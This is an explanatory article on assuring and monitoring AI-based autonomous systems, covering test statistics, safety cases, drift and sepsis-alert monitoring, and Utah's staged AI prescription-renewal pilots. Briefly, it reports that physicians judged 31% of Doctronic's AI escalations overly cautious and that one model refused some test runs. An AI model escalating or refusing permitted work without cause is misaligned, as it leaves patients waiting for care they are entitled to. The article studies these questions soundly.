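On average, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from versions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from versions it got wrong only sometimes. A majority vote over several runs can correct occasional errors but not consistent ones. Repeating the same question made almost no difference for GPT-6.2 Astra, so testers would learn more about it from new versions than from extra runs.

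How testers should count their trials depends on whether failures are random or tied to particular scenarios. Suppose a system passes 300 scenarios ten times each. If its failures are purely random, these runs count as 3,000 trials and support a failure rate below one in 1,000. If it always fails certain scenarios and never fails the others, they count as only 300 trials and support a rate below about one in 100. Testers who don't know which applies should use the lower count.

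Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that earlier models had got wrong at least once, so these percentages do not predict errors in everyday use. The tasks are also mostly puzzles about text and images, not medical or industrial decisions. But the results show that a test result applies only to the configuration tested. GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 runs right on 92.4% of tasks at the higher reasoning effort, but on only 74.3% at low effort. A hospital that chose the lower setting to save money could not rely on tests at the higher one. Testers should also record missing answers separately from wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of runs, and in a working controller each refusal would trigger the fallback.

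### Planning and recording the evidence

No single method provides enough evidence that a system is safe. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) examines why safety arguments remain less certain for AI-based systems than for conventional ones, and concludes that combining several extensions of conventional methods may narrow the gap.

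Stage 8 of the SACE guidance, which Hawkins and colleagues revised in July 2026, sets out how to combine the evidence. Developers first write a strategy explaining how their proofs, simulations and tests together provide adequate verification. They then write a more detailed plan that lists and justifies each activity. For tests, the plan has to show that they cover every safety requirement, a wide enough range of conditions and scenarios in the operating domain, and enough rare but dangerous cases, and that the test environment is realistic enough. For proofs, it has to justify each simplification in the model and explain why the proved property means the same as the safety requirement.

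The developers also keep a log of what they did, who did it and when, including any problems and how they fixed them. Otherwise, a team could repeat a test campaign until the system passes. A system that fails once in 1,000 cases has a 5% chance of passing all 2,995 trials in a campaign. If the team makes a trivial change after each failed campaign and runs up to ten campaigns, the chance that one passes is about 40%. The final report would look the same as if the system had passed the first time, and only the log would show the earlier attempts.

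## Monitoring the system in use

A system that was safe at release can become unsafe without any change to its software, for example if sensors wear out, a hospital starts to admit sicker patients, or a plant switches to a different feed. Engineers can look for such changes in the system's inputs and actions, how well its estimator predicts the next reading, how often a shield or a person intervenes, and the outcomes for the patient or plant. The early signals arrive within seconds but are weak evidence of harm. Outcomes are direct evidence, but they can take weeks to arrive, and chance affects each one.

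### What each signal reveals

Inputs are the easiest to monitor. Engineers compare recent readings with those collected before release, including their average, their spread and how many are missing. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend formal statistical tests for this because their rate of false alarms is known. These tests can detect a new model of sensor or an older group of patients, but they miss *concept drift*, in which the inputs look the same but their relationship to the outcome has changed. Suppose a ward starts using a drug that makes patients more sensitive to insulin. A glucose reading of 180 mg/dL is as common as before, but the right dose for it is now smaller.

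Tests for changes in a model's inputs also raise alarms when the changes are harmless. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) therefore tests for a rise in the model's errors instead, but this requires knowing the right answers.

A controller that keeps a belief can predict each reading before it arrives, so engineers can measure how surprising the reading is. For a Kalman filter, the measure is

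z = (reading − predicted reading) / √(variance of the prediction + variance of the sensor noise)

In the earlier example, the filter predicted a level of 5.0 meters, with variances of 0.04 and 0.01. A reading of 5.3 meters gives z = 1.3, which is unremarkable, while a reading of 9 meters gives z = 18. A single reading can reveal that the sensor or the model is wrong, but not which one. If a filter had predicted the Texas City level from the flow readings, the falling level reading would have given a z far from zero. Readings that are too predictable suggest a stuck sensor. But this check misses a glucose sensor that always reads 20 mg/dL too high, because each reading is still consistent with the one before.

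A log records each action as soon as the system takes it. If an insulin pump's daily dose rises by 40% while the glucose readings stay the same, the patient may be ill, the tube may be leaking or the sensor may be reading high. The log is less useful when the system should have done something unusual and didn't, for example when a pump keeps its normal rate during a glucose rise it has not detected.

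Shield interventions and escalations are more common than accidents, so a change in their rate shows up sooner. The vessel's trip should act only about once in 1,000 years, according to the earlier layer calculation. If it acts in the first year, engineers should recheck the figures in that calculation, even if nobody was hurt. A fall in interventions is harder to interpret, because a shield that relies on a stuck sensor also stops intervening. Escalations can rise for reasons unrelated to danger, as when unreadable images became more common in the retinopathy program while the share with signs of disease barely changed.

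### Recognizing the edge of the operating domain

Stage 7 of the SACE guidance deals with systems that leave their operating domain. Hawkins and colleagues list several ways this can happen. Conditions may change suddenly, the system may detect the boundary late or not at all, or it may detect the boundary but have nobody to hand over to. The boundary may also be vague, as in their example of a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow. When rain turns to sleet and then to snow, it is unclear when the robot should stop.

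Developers have to write down how the system will detect the boundary and then examine four situations: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside, and re-entering. In each, they check whether the system could detect the boundary too early or too late, miss it, detect one that isn't there, or maintain its judgment for too long or too short a time.

Because sensors are noisy and slow, the system may need to work within a smaller domain than the one it can handle. Hawkins and colleagues describe a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20, but uses a single limit of 12. If the wind hovers around 12, the drone could switch in and out of autonomous operation every few seconds. Developers could prevent this by letting the drone resume autonomous operation only after the wind has stayed below 10 for several minutes.

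Some features of the domain have no sensor, so the system has to rely on a proxy. In another of the SACE examples, a car that must not drive itself in very heavy rain uses its automatic wipers' switch to rapid as the proxy. This works because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the limit. Showing that a proxy errs on the safe side is much harder when nobody measures the feature itself.

Suppose the insulin system's domain excludes fasting patients, who would receive 2% of doses. The system has no record of who is fasting, so it treats patients as fasting if nobody has entered a meal for eight hours. This rule catches 80% of the doses for fasting patients, but it also flags 10% of other doses because staff forget to enter meals. Out of 10,000 doses, it correctly flags 160, wrongly flags 980 and misses 40. Monitoring the inputs would not catch those 40 if the glucose readings before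 them look normal. At the 30% rate of dangerous lows assumed earlier for fasting patients, the missed doses would cause about 12 dangerous lows.

A safer rule would require evidence that the patient is inside the domain. For example, the system might dose only if a nurse had confirmed a recent meal, and hand over to a nurse if that record was missing. Nurses would get more handovers, and the rule would still fail if a nurse confirmed a meal that the patient did not eat.

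### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms if the hazard is rare. Suppose a hazard is present in one hour out of 1,000, and the monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In 100,000 hours there are 100 hazardous ones, which produce 90 correct alarms. The other 99,900 produce 999 false ones. The chance that an alarm is right is therefore

90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

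On a ward with 25 patients, staff would get about six false alarms a day and one correct alarm every two days. Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of correct alarms to only 9%. Specificity would have to be about 99.9% for half of the alarms to be correct.

To reduce false alarms, the monitor could check twice within the hour and raise an alarm only if both checks find a hazard. If the two checks' errors are independent, sensitivity falls to 81%, but 89% of alarms are right. If half of the false alarms come from a fault that lasts until the second check, only 14% of alarms are right. Whether such a monitor is worth having depends on how staff must respond to an alarm. If 8% of alarms are right, staff would respond about 12 times for each hazard they found, which is reasonable if the response is a finger-prick blood test but not if it is an emergency shutdown.

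### Epic's sepsis alert

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model gave alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, and fewer than 3% (183 patients) had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics.

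Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63 in the Michigan team's evaluation, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes much of the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. A model can score well on that definition by predicting what clinicians have already noticed. The Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened.

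Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations, where 0.5 is no better than chance. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. The model could therefore start to perform worse at a hospital that opens a cancer ward.

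Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. The table shows the results when each health system sets the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Score that triggers an alert | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
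|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, but most alerts were still false. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon, because sepsis was rarer there. The thresholds differ so much that one hospital could not safely copy another's. The first column leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival without a blood count, because the model gives no reliable score that early. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

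The study was not designed to show whether the alerts save lives. In August 2025, 95 health care organizations used the new version, and more than 100 still used the original.

### Control charts and sequential tests

When outcomes are random, a few extra harms may be bad luck. If a team tests for a rise in harms every month and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Control charts and sequential tests can account for repeated checking.

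A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart, a method from 1954, keeps a running score S:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is 1 if case t ends in harm and 0 otherwise. To detect a rise in the harm rate from p₀ to p₁, engineers set k to about (p₁ − p₀) / ln(p₁/p₀). For example, if 1% of doses normally cause harm and the team wants to detect a doubling to 2%, k is 0.0144. Each harm then adds almost 1 to the score, and about 70 harmless cases cancel it. The score keeps returning to zero at the normal rate, when harm occurs once every 100 cases on average, but climbs at the doubled rate, when it occurs once every 50.

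If the alarm sounds when the score passes 5, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 12,000 cases and detects the doubling after about 700 cases on average. By then about 14 patients have come to harm, seven more than usual. Lowering the limit to 4 cuts the delay to about 530 cases but more than doubles the frequency of false alarms.

Rarer harms take longer to detect. If the normal rate were one in 10,000, detecting a doubling would take about 70,000 cases, which is a good reason to chart shield interventions as well. Detection also takes longer when the increase is confined to a small group. If the rate doubles from 1% only in a group that receives 2% of doses, the team needs about 700 cases from that group, or 35,000 overall.

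A *sequential test* limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. One simple version keeps a running product that starts at 1, doubles with each harm and is multiplied by 0.98/0.99 with each harmless case. These factors are how much likelier each result is at a 2% harm rate than at 1%. The team raises an alarm if the product reaches 20. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of this ever happening is at most one in 20, however often the team looks. If the rate is 2% from the start, the product reaches 20 after about 800 cases. But if the rate doubles after 5,000 normal cases, the product is by then so small that detection takes nearly 5,000 more. The CUSUM score cannot fall below zero, so the chart detects a late change faster, but it will eventually give a false alarm even if the rate never rises.

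### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, consider a model that predicts whether a patient will make an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. A hospital that discharges 50 patients a day needs two weeks to collect 700 cases and another 30 days to learn the last outcomes. By then it has used the model on 2,200 patients.

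The team also has to wait the full 30 days before counting a case. A return to hospital is on record the day it happens, while a patient who stays well counts as a success only on day 30. Using only the outcomes known so far would exaggerate the failure rate, and treating unknown outcomes as successes would understate it.

Some outcomes are never observed. If a screening system clears a patient, that patient may not see an eye doctor for years, so nobody finds out whether the system was right unless the clinic examines a random sample of cleared patients. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) notes that the true answers are usually unavailable when a detector has to decide whether the data has shifted, so it must rely on the inputs. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tries to detect, without using any true answers, the changes that increase a model's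 errors. Any such method has to infer errors from other data, and it can fail if the relationship between the errors and that data changes, as it may under concept drift.

### Outcomes that the system changes

A correct alert can look false when treatment prevents the deterioration it predicted. Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Clinicians treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 deteriorations. Ten patients deteriorate, so the alert appears to be right 10% of the time instead of 40%. If the treatment improves, the alert will appear even less accurate.

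Feng and colleagues, some of whom work for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), show that if clinicians tend to treat patients with high predicted risk, this bias makes the high-risk predictions look less accurate than they are and the low-risk ones look more accurate.

The bias may have made the alerts look better than they were in the evaluation of Epic's second version. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could look correct even if it was wrong. The researchers think the effect was limited, since sepsis rates did not change after the new version was introduced and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

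Random treatment decisions can remove the bias. In the hospital-return example, clinicians might leave a random 20% of flagged patients without an early follow-up appointment. Each of those patients then counts five times in the estimate of what happens without the appointment. A hospital could randomize follow-up appointments, but it could hardly withhold treatment for suspected sepsis.

Without randomization, analysts can estimate each patient's chance of treatment from the records. They must assume that there is no hidden confounding and that every kind of patient sometimes goes untreated. The second assumption is more likely to fail when the model is accurate, because clinicians then follow it more closely. It fails completely for an autonomous system that always takes the action it rates best.

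*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) discusses monitoring a model using only patients who received standard care. This works best if clinicians are not treating the patients for whom the model has become worse.

Feng and colleagues also compared each patient's predicted risk under the treatment they received with their outcome. This method avoids the weights and checks whether predictions have become overconfident. In 12 simulated settings, it was consistently the best of the methods that corrected for treatment. An uncorrected chart was sometimes the fastest to detect a real decline and sometimes among the slowest. Randomizing treatment helped only in some settings. However, the overconfidence check can raise an alarm over a small group for whom the model was never well calibrated.

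### What regulators require

US rules require manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their medical devices may have caused, normally within 30 days of learning of them. But someone first has to connect the harm with the device, which is difficult if the error was a plausible dose or a missing alert. If people report only one harm in ten, a chart based on reports needs about 7,000 cases instead of 700 to detect the doubling in the earlier example. A news story that doubles the reporting rate would also look the same on the chart as a real doubling of harm.

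Few manufacturers have planned to look for problems themselves. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found surveillance plans for only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the FDA. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the agency acknowledged that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. It asked companies and hospitals which measures they use and what prompts them to investigate further.

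The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on managing AI devices throughout their life covers monitoring after release, according to MedTech Dive. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the coming year. In a discussion paper issued in August, the FDA (2026) also asks how to monitor devices that use generative AI. The law firm Katten notes that such devices may give different outputs for the same input and keep changing after release.

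The rules on what a manufacturer may do once monitoring finds a problem are more settled. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer describes future updates and how it will test them. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that an approved device needs no further application for a change that follows the plan, as long as the device remains safe and effective. The FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI devices, from August 2025, is not binding. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that companies must make the changes exactly as planned, so fixing an unforeseen problem may still require a new application.

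*SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes an example surveillance plan in which staff review the model's calibration and its AUROC in different groups every quarter. They revalidate the model if the condition's prevalence changes by more than 10% or if the AUROC falls below 0.72. Clear triggers are useful, but at 50 patients a day, 4,500 would pass between reviews. The plan also sets no calibration limit that triggers revalidation, and the AUROC would stay the same even if every predicted risk were half what it should be.

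In chemical plants, IEC 61511 requires operators to compare how often each safety function has to act with how often its designers assumed it would. US process safety rules require companies to start investigating any incident that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release within 48 hours of the incident. The US rules were already in force when managers at Texas City failed to investigate the earlier startups.

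## Making the safety case and releasing autonomy in stages

A passed test or a control chart with no alarms supports releasing a system only if someone can explain what the result implies about patients or plants the system has not yet encountered. Developers usually set out this explanation in a safety case, which consists of *claims*, the *evidence* for each one, and the *assumptions* that connect the two. Habli and colleagues argue that a safety case helps by making implicit assumptions explicit, so that other people can question them.

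In the SACE guidance, Hawkins and colleagues start from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its working life. They split this into one claim about operation inside the operating domain and another about operation outside it. To support the first claim, developers argue that they have found the hazardous scenarios and that the system's specified behavior deals with them. Hawkins and colleagues do not define "sufficiently safe" but assume that someone has already decided what it means, after weighing the new risks of autonomy against its benefits.

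### An argument for one decision

Suppose a hospital is considering whether to let its insulin system raise a patient's infusion without asking a nurse. The main claim is that this decision is safe enough for adults on the ward who wear one model of sensor. Four narrower claims support it, again with invented numbers:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt to address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain: the patient has eaten in the past four hours | A nurse's record of the meal | The patient ate the recorded meal | How often do patients leave a meal unfinished? |
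| Hidden state: true glucose is within 18 mg/dL of the estimate at least 90% of the time | 99 sensor readings paired with blood tests | New readings resemble the old ones | Nurses chose the doses when the team collected the pairs |
| Residual risk: fewer than one increase in 1,000 causes a dangerous low | 2,995 simulated increases without one | Simulated sensor errors resemble real ones | Do real errors last longer? |
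| Outside the domain: without a meal record, the pump returns to a preset rate and a nurse takes over within 30 minutes | Timed tests with missing records | Nurses respond as fast at night | All the tests took place during the day |

Hawkins and colleagues use the term *assurance claim points* for places where developers have to argue separately that their confidence is justified. The last column gives one for each claim. The team could address the doubt about the hidden state by collecting new pairs while the system chooses the doses.

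If the team is 95% sure of each of the four claims and its errors are independent, there is about a 19% chance that at least one claim is wrong. The evidence for one claim can also depend on another claim being true. If a patient has not eaten the recorded meal, the 2,995 simulated increases in patients who had eaten are not evidence about that patient.

### Looking only for support

People who set out to show that a system is safe can easily collect supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, made this criticism of safety cases in 2011 and argued that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

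In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A British inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year flying record was safe anyway.

The team can partly remedy this by writing beside each claim a result that would make them withdraw it, and having someone else look for that result. For the glucose estimate, that result could be 16 or more misses in the next 100 paired readings. If the true coverage were 90%, this would happen about 4% of the time.

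### Five levels of clinical autonomy

The case also has to state how much authority the system will have. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels:

| Level | Role of the system |
|---|---|
| A0 | Gives information |
| A1 | Gives advice |
| A2 | Prepares an action, which a person must authorize in each case |
| A3 | Carries out actions by itself within set bounds |
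| A4 | Manages care autonomously and adapts as it goes |

The level applies to a particular task and action in a particular workflow, so the same software can work at different levels. A program that drafts prescriptions is at A2 if a physician has to approve each one, but at A3 if it sends them straight to the pharmacy, even if a physician reads all of them the next day.

Liu and Liu propose an *autonomy safety case* that links the system's authority to evidence from the setting where it works and to the remaining risks. If the conditions behind that authority no longer hold, the hospital should withhold the action, move the system down a level or suspend it. They accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks, and do not treat A4 as a goal. The scheme still needs independent evaluation, including whether different people would assign the same level to the same system.

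### Doctronic's prescription renewals

Utah is testing the step from A2 to A3. In October 2025 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI renews prescriptions, and the service opened in January 2026. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived rules that would have prevented the service, and that the FDA signaled it did not plan to intervene. A renewal costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

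The signed text, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, describes each step. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system then checks Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician. Otherwise it asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests that were due. It can then either renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalate the case. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

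The original list has 192 drugs in nine classes, including blood pressure tablets, inhalers, antidepressants and contraceptives. It excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The state later removed flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache tablets.

The agreement has three phases:

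| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterward |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The state has since tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now needs 250 prescriptions of its own and the office's approval before it can leave phase 1. If the groups match the nine classes, the old rule would have allowed a move after an average of only 28 cases per group. Even under the new rule, individual drugs would get little testing. The cardiovascular class has about 40 drugs, so 250 renewals would average about six per drug.

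### Early results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew. They asked for more information, such as laboratory results, in the other 9%, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. A second physician then reviewed those cases. For 97% of all the recommendations, at least one of the two physicians considered renewal appropriate.

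The 97% figure is generous because only the objections got a second opinion. If a second physician had also reviewed the approvals and independently objected to 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of the recommendations. But some of the disagreement may reflect ordinary differences between physicians. Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

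The physicians considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious, which amounts to about nine of every 100 requests. One of Doctronic's chief executives told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. This might also turn some justified escalations into approvals, so the count toward 250 should restart after any tuning.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in each disagreement as minor to moderate at worst. An outside team deliberately attacking the system had found possible vulnerabilities, but the office thought they were unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

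Later figures show that the pilot has grown slowly. Nonalgorithmic cites data published by the Utah broadcaster KUER in October 2026, which show 2,317 requests from January through September. The AI completed fewer than 600 of them, about a quarter. This may not contradict the earlier 72%, because some patients may have dropped out or failed a check before the AI made a recommendation. But even if all the completed requests counted toward phase 1, nine equal groups would have fewer than 67 prescriptions each. The office's FAQ mentions no group that has moved to phase 2, and says any extension beyond October 2026 is up to the office.

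### The dispute over health records

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. They argued that a physician who renews a drug also reassesses the patient, adjusts the dose, and checks for side effects and new interactions. Without this review, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

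The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a physician still approved every renewal. That answer is reasonable for phase 1 but does not address the later phases, when patients would receive drugs before a physician looked at the case. In May the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the board.

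The most detailed argument concerns the AI's access to patient information. In a memorandum of May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) compared a full electronic health record with the Surescripts dispensing record. A full record may include blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, allergies and hospital discharge notes. The dispensing data may still show a prescription as active after a hospital has stopped the drug.

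The office replied to its critics that much ordinary prescribing happens without a full record. Emergency doctors and telehealth services often lack one, and covering physicians may approve a queue of refills with little individual review. Most states let pharmacists give a limited refill when they cannot reach the prescriber. But the office accepted that these comparisons are incomplete. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. A patient's history also matters most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic renews.

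The memorandum set out three options:

| Option | Rule |
|---|---|
| A | Doctronic may renew a drug only after retrieving the patient's record or giving the patient a free telehealth visit |
| B | Doctronic must recommend one of these, but patients may decline, and the company records their reasons |
| C | No new requirement |

The office recommended B. It expected A to restrict access, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. But under A those patients could still get a renewal by accepting the free visit, so the loss of access depends on how many would refuse it.

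The office also argued that A would add little safety because the drug list already excludes the drugs for which a full record matters most. Its own examples weaken this argument. It mentions kidney tests for people on metformin, a diabetes drug, and liver tests for people on statins, but the list includes metformin and five statins.

The memorandum also proposed stricter rules for some listed drugs. Patients on certain blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before every refill, see a physician after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. For these drugs, the proposals come close to option A. The office also wanted Doctronic to remove terms of service that denied liability for malpractice.

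### What agreement cannot reveal

In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed they were safe. The College argued that agreement with physicians alone does not establish safety, and that evaluators should also check whether the AI misses clinically important problems.

Suppose 1,000 patients ask to renew metformin, and 20 of them have developed kidney disease that appears only in a blood test at another clinic. These 20 feel well and answer every question honestly. The AI and the physician see the same answers and dispensing record, and both approve all 20. If they disagree about 30 of the other patients, their overall agreement is 97%. It could also be 97% if no patients had kidney disease, or if 200 did.

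In POMDP terms, the AI's and the physician's decisions both depend on the observation o, while the harm also depends on the hidden state s. Agreement measures how similarly they respond to o, not P(s | o), the probability of each state given o. A reviewer may notice that information is missing, as some of Doctronic's physicians did, but cannot know what it would have shown. Agreement can rise further when physicians defer to the AI.

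Outside reviewers who read only the same case logs would have the same problem. In March, an opinion article summarized in Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one. To detect shared mistakes, its reviewers would need information that Doctronic's physicians did not have.

They could retrieve full records for a random sample of approved renewals and ask physicians to decide again. If full records would reveal an overlooked serious problem in 2% of approvals, a sample of 300 would contain six such cases on average and have a 99.8% chance of containing at least one. Patients who refuse to share their records would be missing from the sample, and they may differ from the rest. Option B's list of reasons for refusing cannot show what their records contain. The state could offer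 a random selection of these patients a free examination and blood test.

### How little a clean start shows

After 250 cases without harm, the earlier bound for trials without a failure rules out only harm rates above about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would harm about 1,200 people. If the next 1,000 cases also caused no harm, the limit would fall to about 0.24%, or 240 people per 100,000 renewals.

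These figures assume that somebody finds every harm, but a patient with a 90-day supply may become ill after the system has moved to the next phase. Phase 1 also cannot show directly how much harm the AI would cause on its own, because physicians can stop a renewal before the patient gets the drug.

Doctronic's agreement lists the results to measure but sets no pass marks. For Legion Health's pilot, which renews psychiatric drugs, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement in the first 250 requests and more than 99% in the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fall short of the first threshold.

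Numerical targets are useful, but a system that falls short of them can still pass by chance when the sample is small. If reviewers disagree with a system 3% of the time, it has about a 13% chance of passing Legion's first test. It would almost certainly fail the second, but by then patients would already have received drugs before a physician reviewed the decisions.

### New prescriptions for acne

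In October 2026 Utah went beyond renewals with a pilot of Nolla Health's AI, which assesses acne from photographs and a patient's answers. It can choose only from approved topical treatments. According to the state's FAQ, it must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot with three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a sample each week. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

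The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives a stricter account in its FAQ. Two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. Before the AI can act alone, it needs at least 95% agreement and no missed exclusions across hundreds of cases. A first stage of 100 patients may not supply that many cases.

If none of the first 100 patients is harmed, the true harm rate could still be as high as about 3%. That is weaker evidence than 250 clean renewals, but the risks are also lower. Acne is visible in a photograph, and a patient can usually stop using a cream if it irritates the skin. Pregnancy is harder to detect. If a patient does not know she is pregnant, the AI and the reviewing physicians may all miss it. The company's report that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its recommendations does not resolve this concern.

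The state's approval also doesn't settle whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised this question with ASCO AI in Oncology and said that states cannot waive federal requirements.

### When to move up or down

Agreement with physicians is a reasonable minimum requirement for more autonomy, because frequent disagreement needs an explanation. But a decision to let the AI renew prescriptions alone should rest on evidence for each part of the safety case:

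| Part of the case | Evidence for moving up | Reason to move down |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | The AI catches test cases that it should exclude, such as a recently stopped drug | It misses an exclusion in use |
| Hidden state | Full records from a random sample rarely change the decision | Dispensing records arrive late or incomplete |
| Residual risk | Follow-up through the whole supply period shows harm below a preset limit in each drug group | A serious preventable harm, or a control chart alarm |
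| Outside the domain | Physicians answer escalations before patients run out of medicine | Patients wait too long for an answer |

Someone other than the developer should check this evidence, and the AI should return to an earlier stage after any major change. Moving back should require less proof than advancing, since patients remain at risk while investigators work out the cause of a problem. Under Nolla's rules, for example, after a severe adverse event the company must notify the state within 24 hours, pause autonomous prescribing and return to full physician review.

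A return to full review works only if enough physicians are available. Suppose a service has grown to 100,000 renewals a month and each review takes three minutes. Full review would then take 5,000 hours a month, or about 30 full-time physicians. Without them, patients could run out of medicine, so the service should keep that capacity available or limit its growth.

How much authority a system gets can also depend on how easily someone could correct its mistakes. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* proposes reassessing delegated authority when a patient's margin for recovery shrinks. Shortening the supply is a simple way to preserve that margin when renewing a prescription. Utah's proposed rules for blood thinners start with a 30-day fill, which gives a physician an earlier chance to find a mistake than a 90-day fill would.
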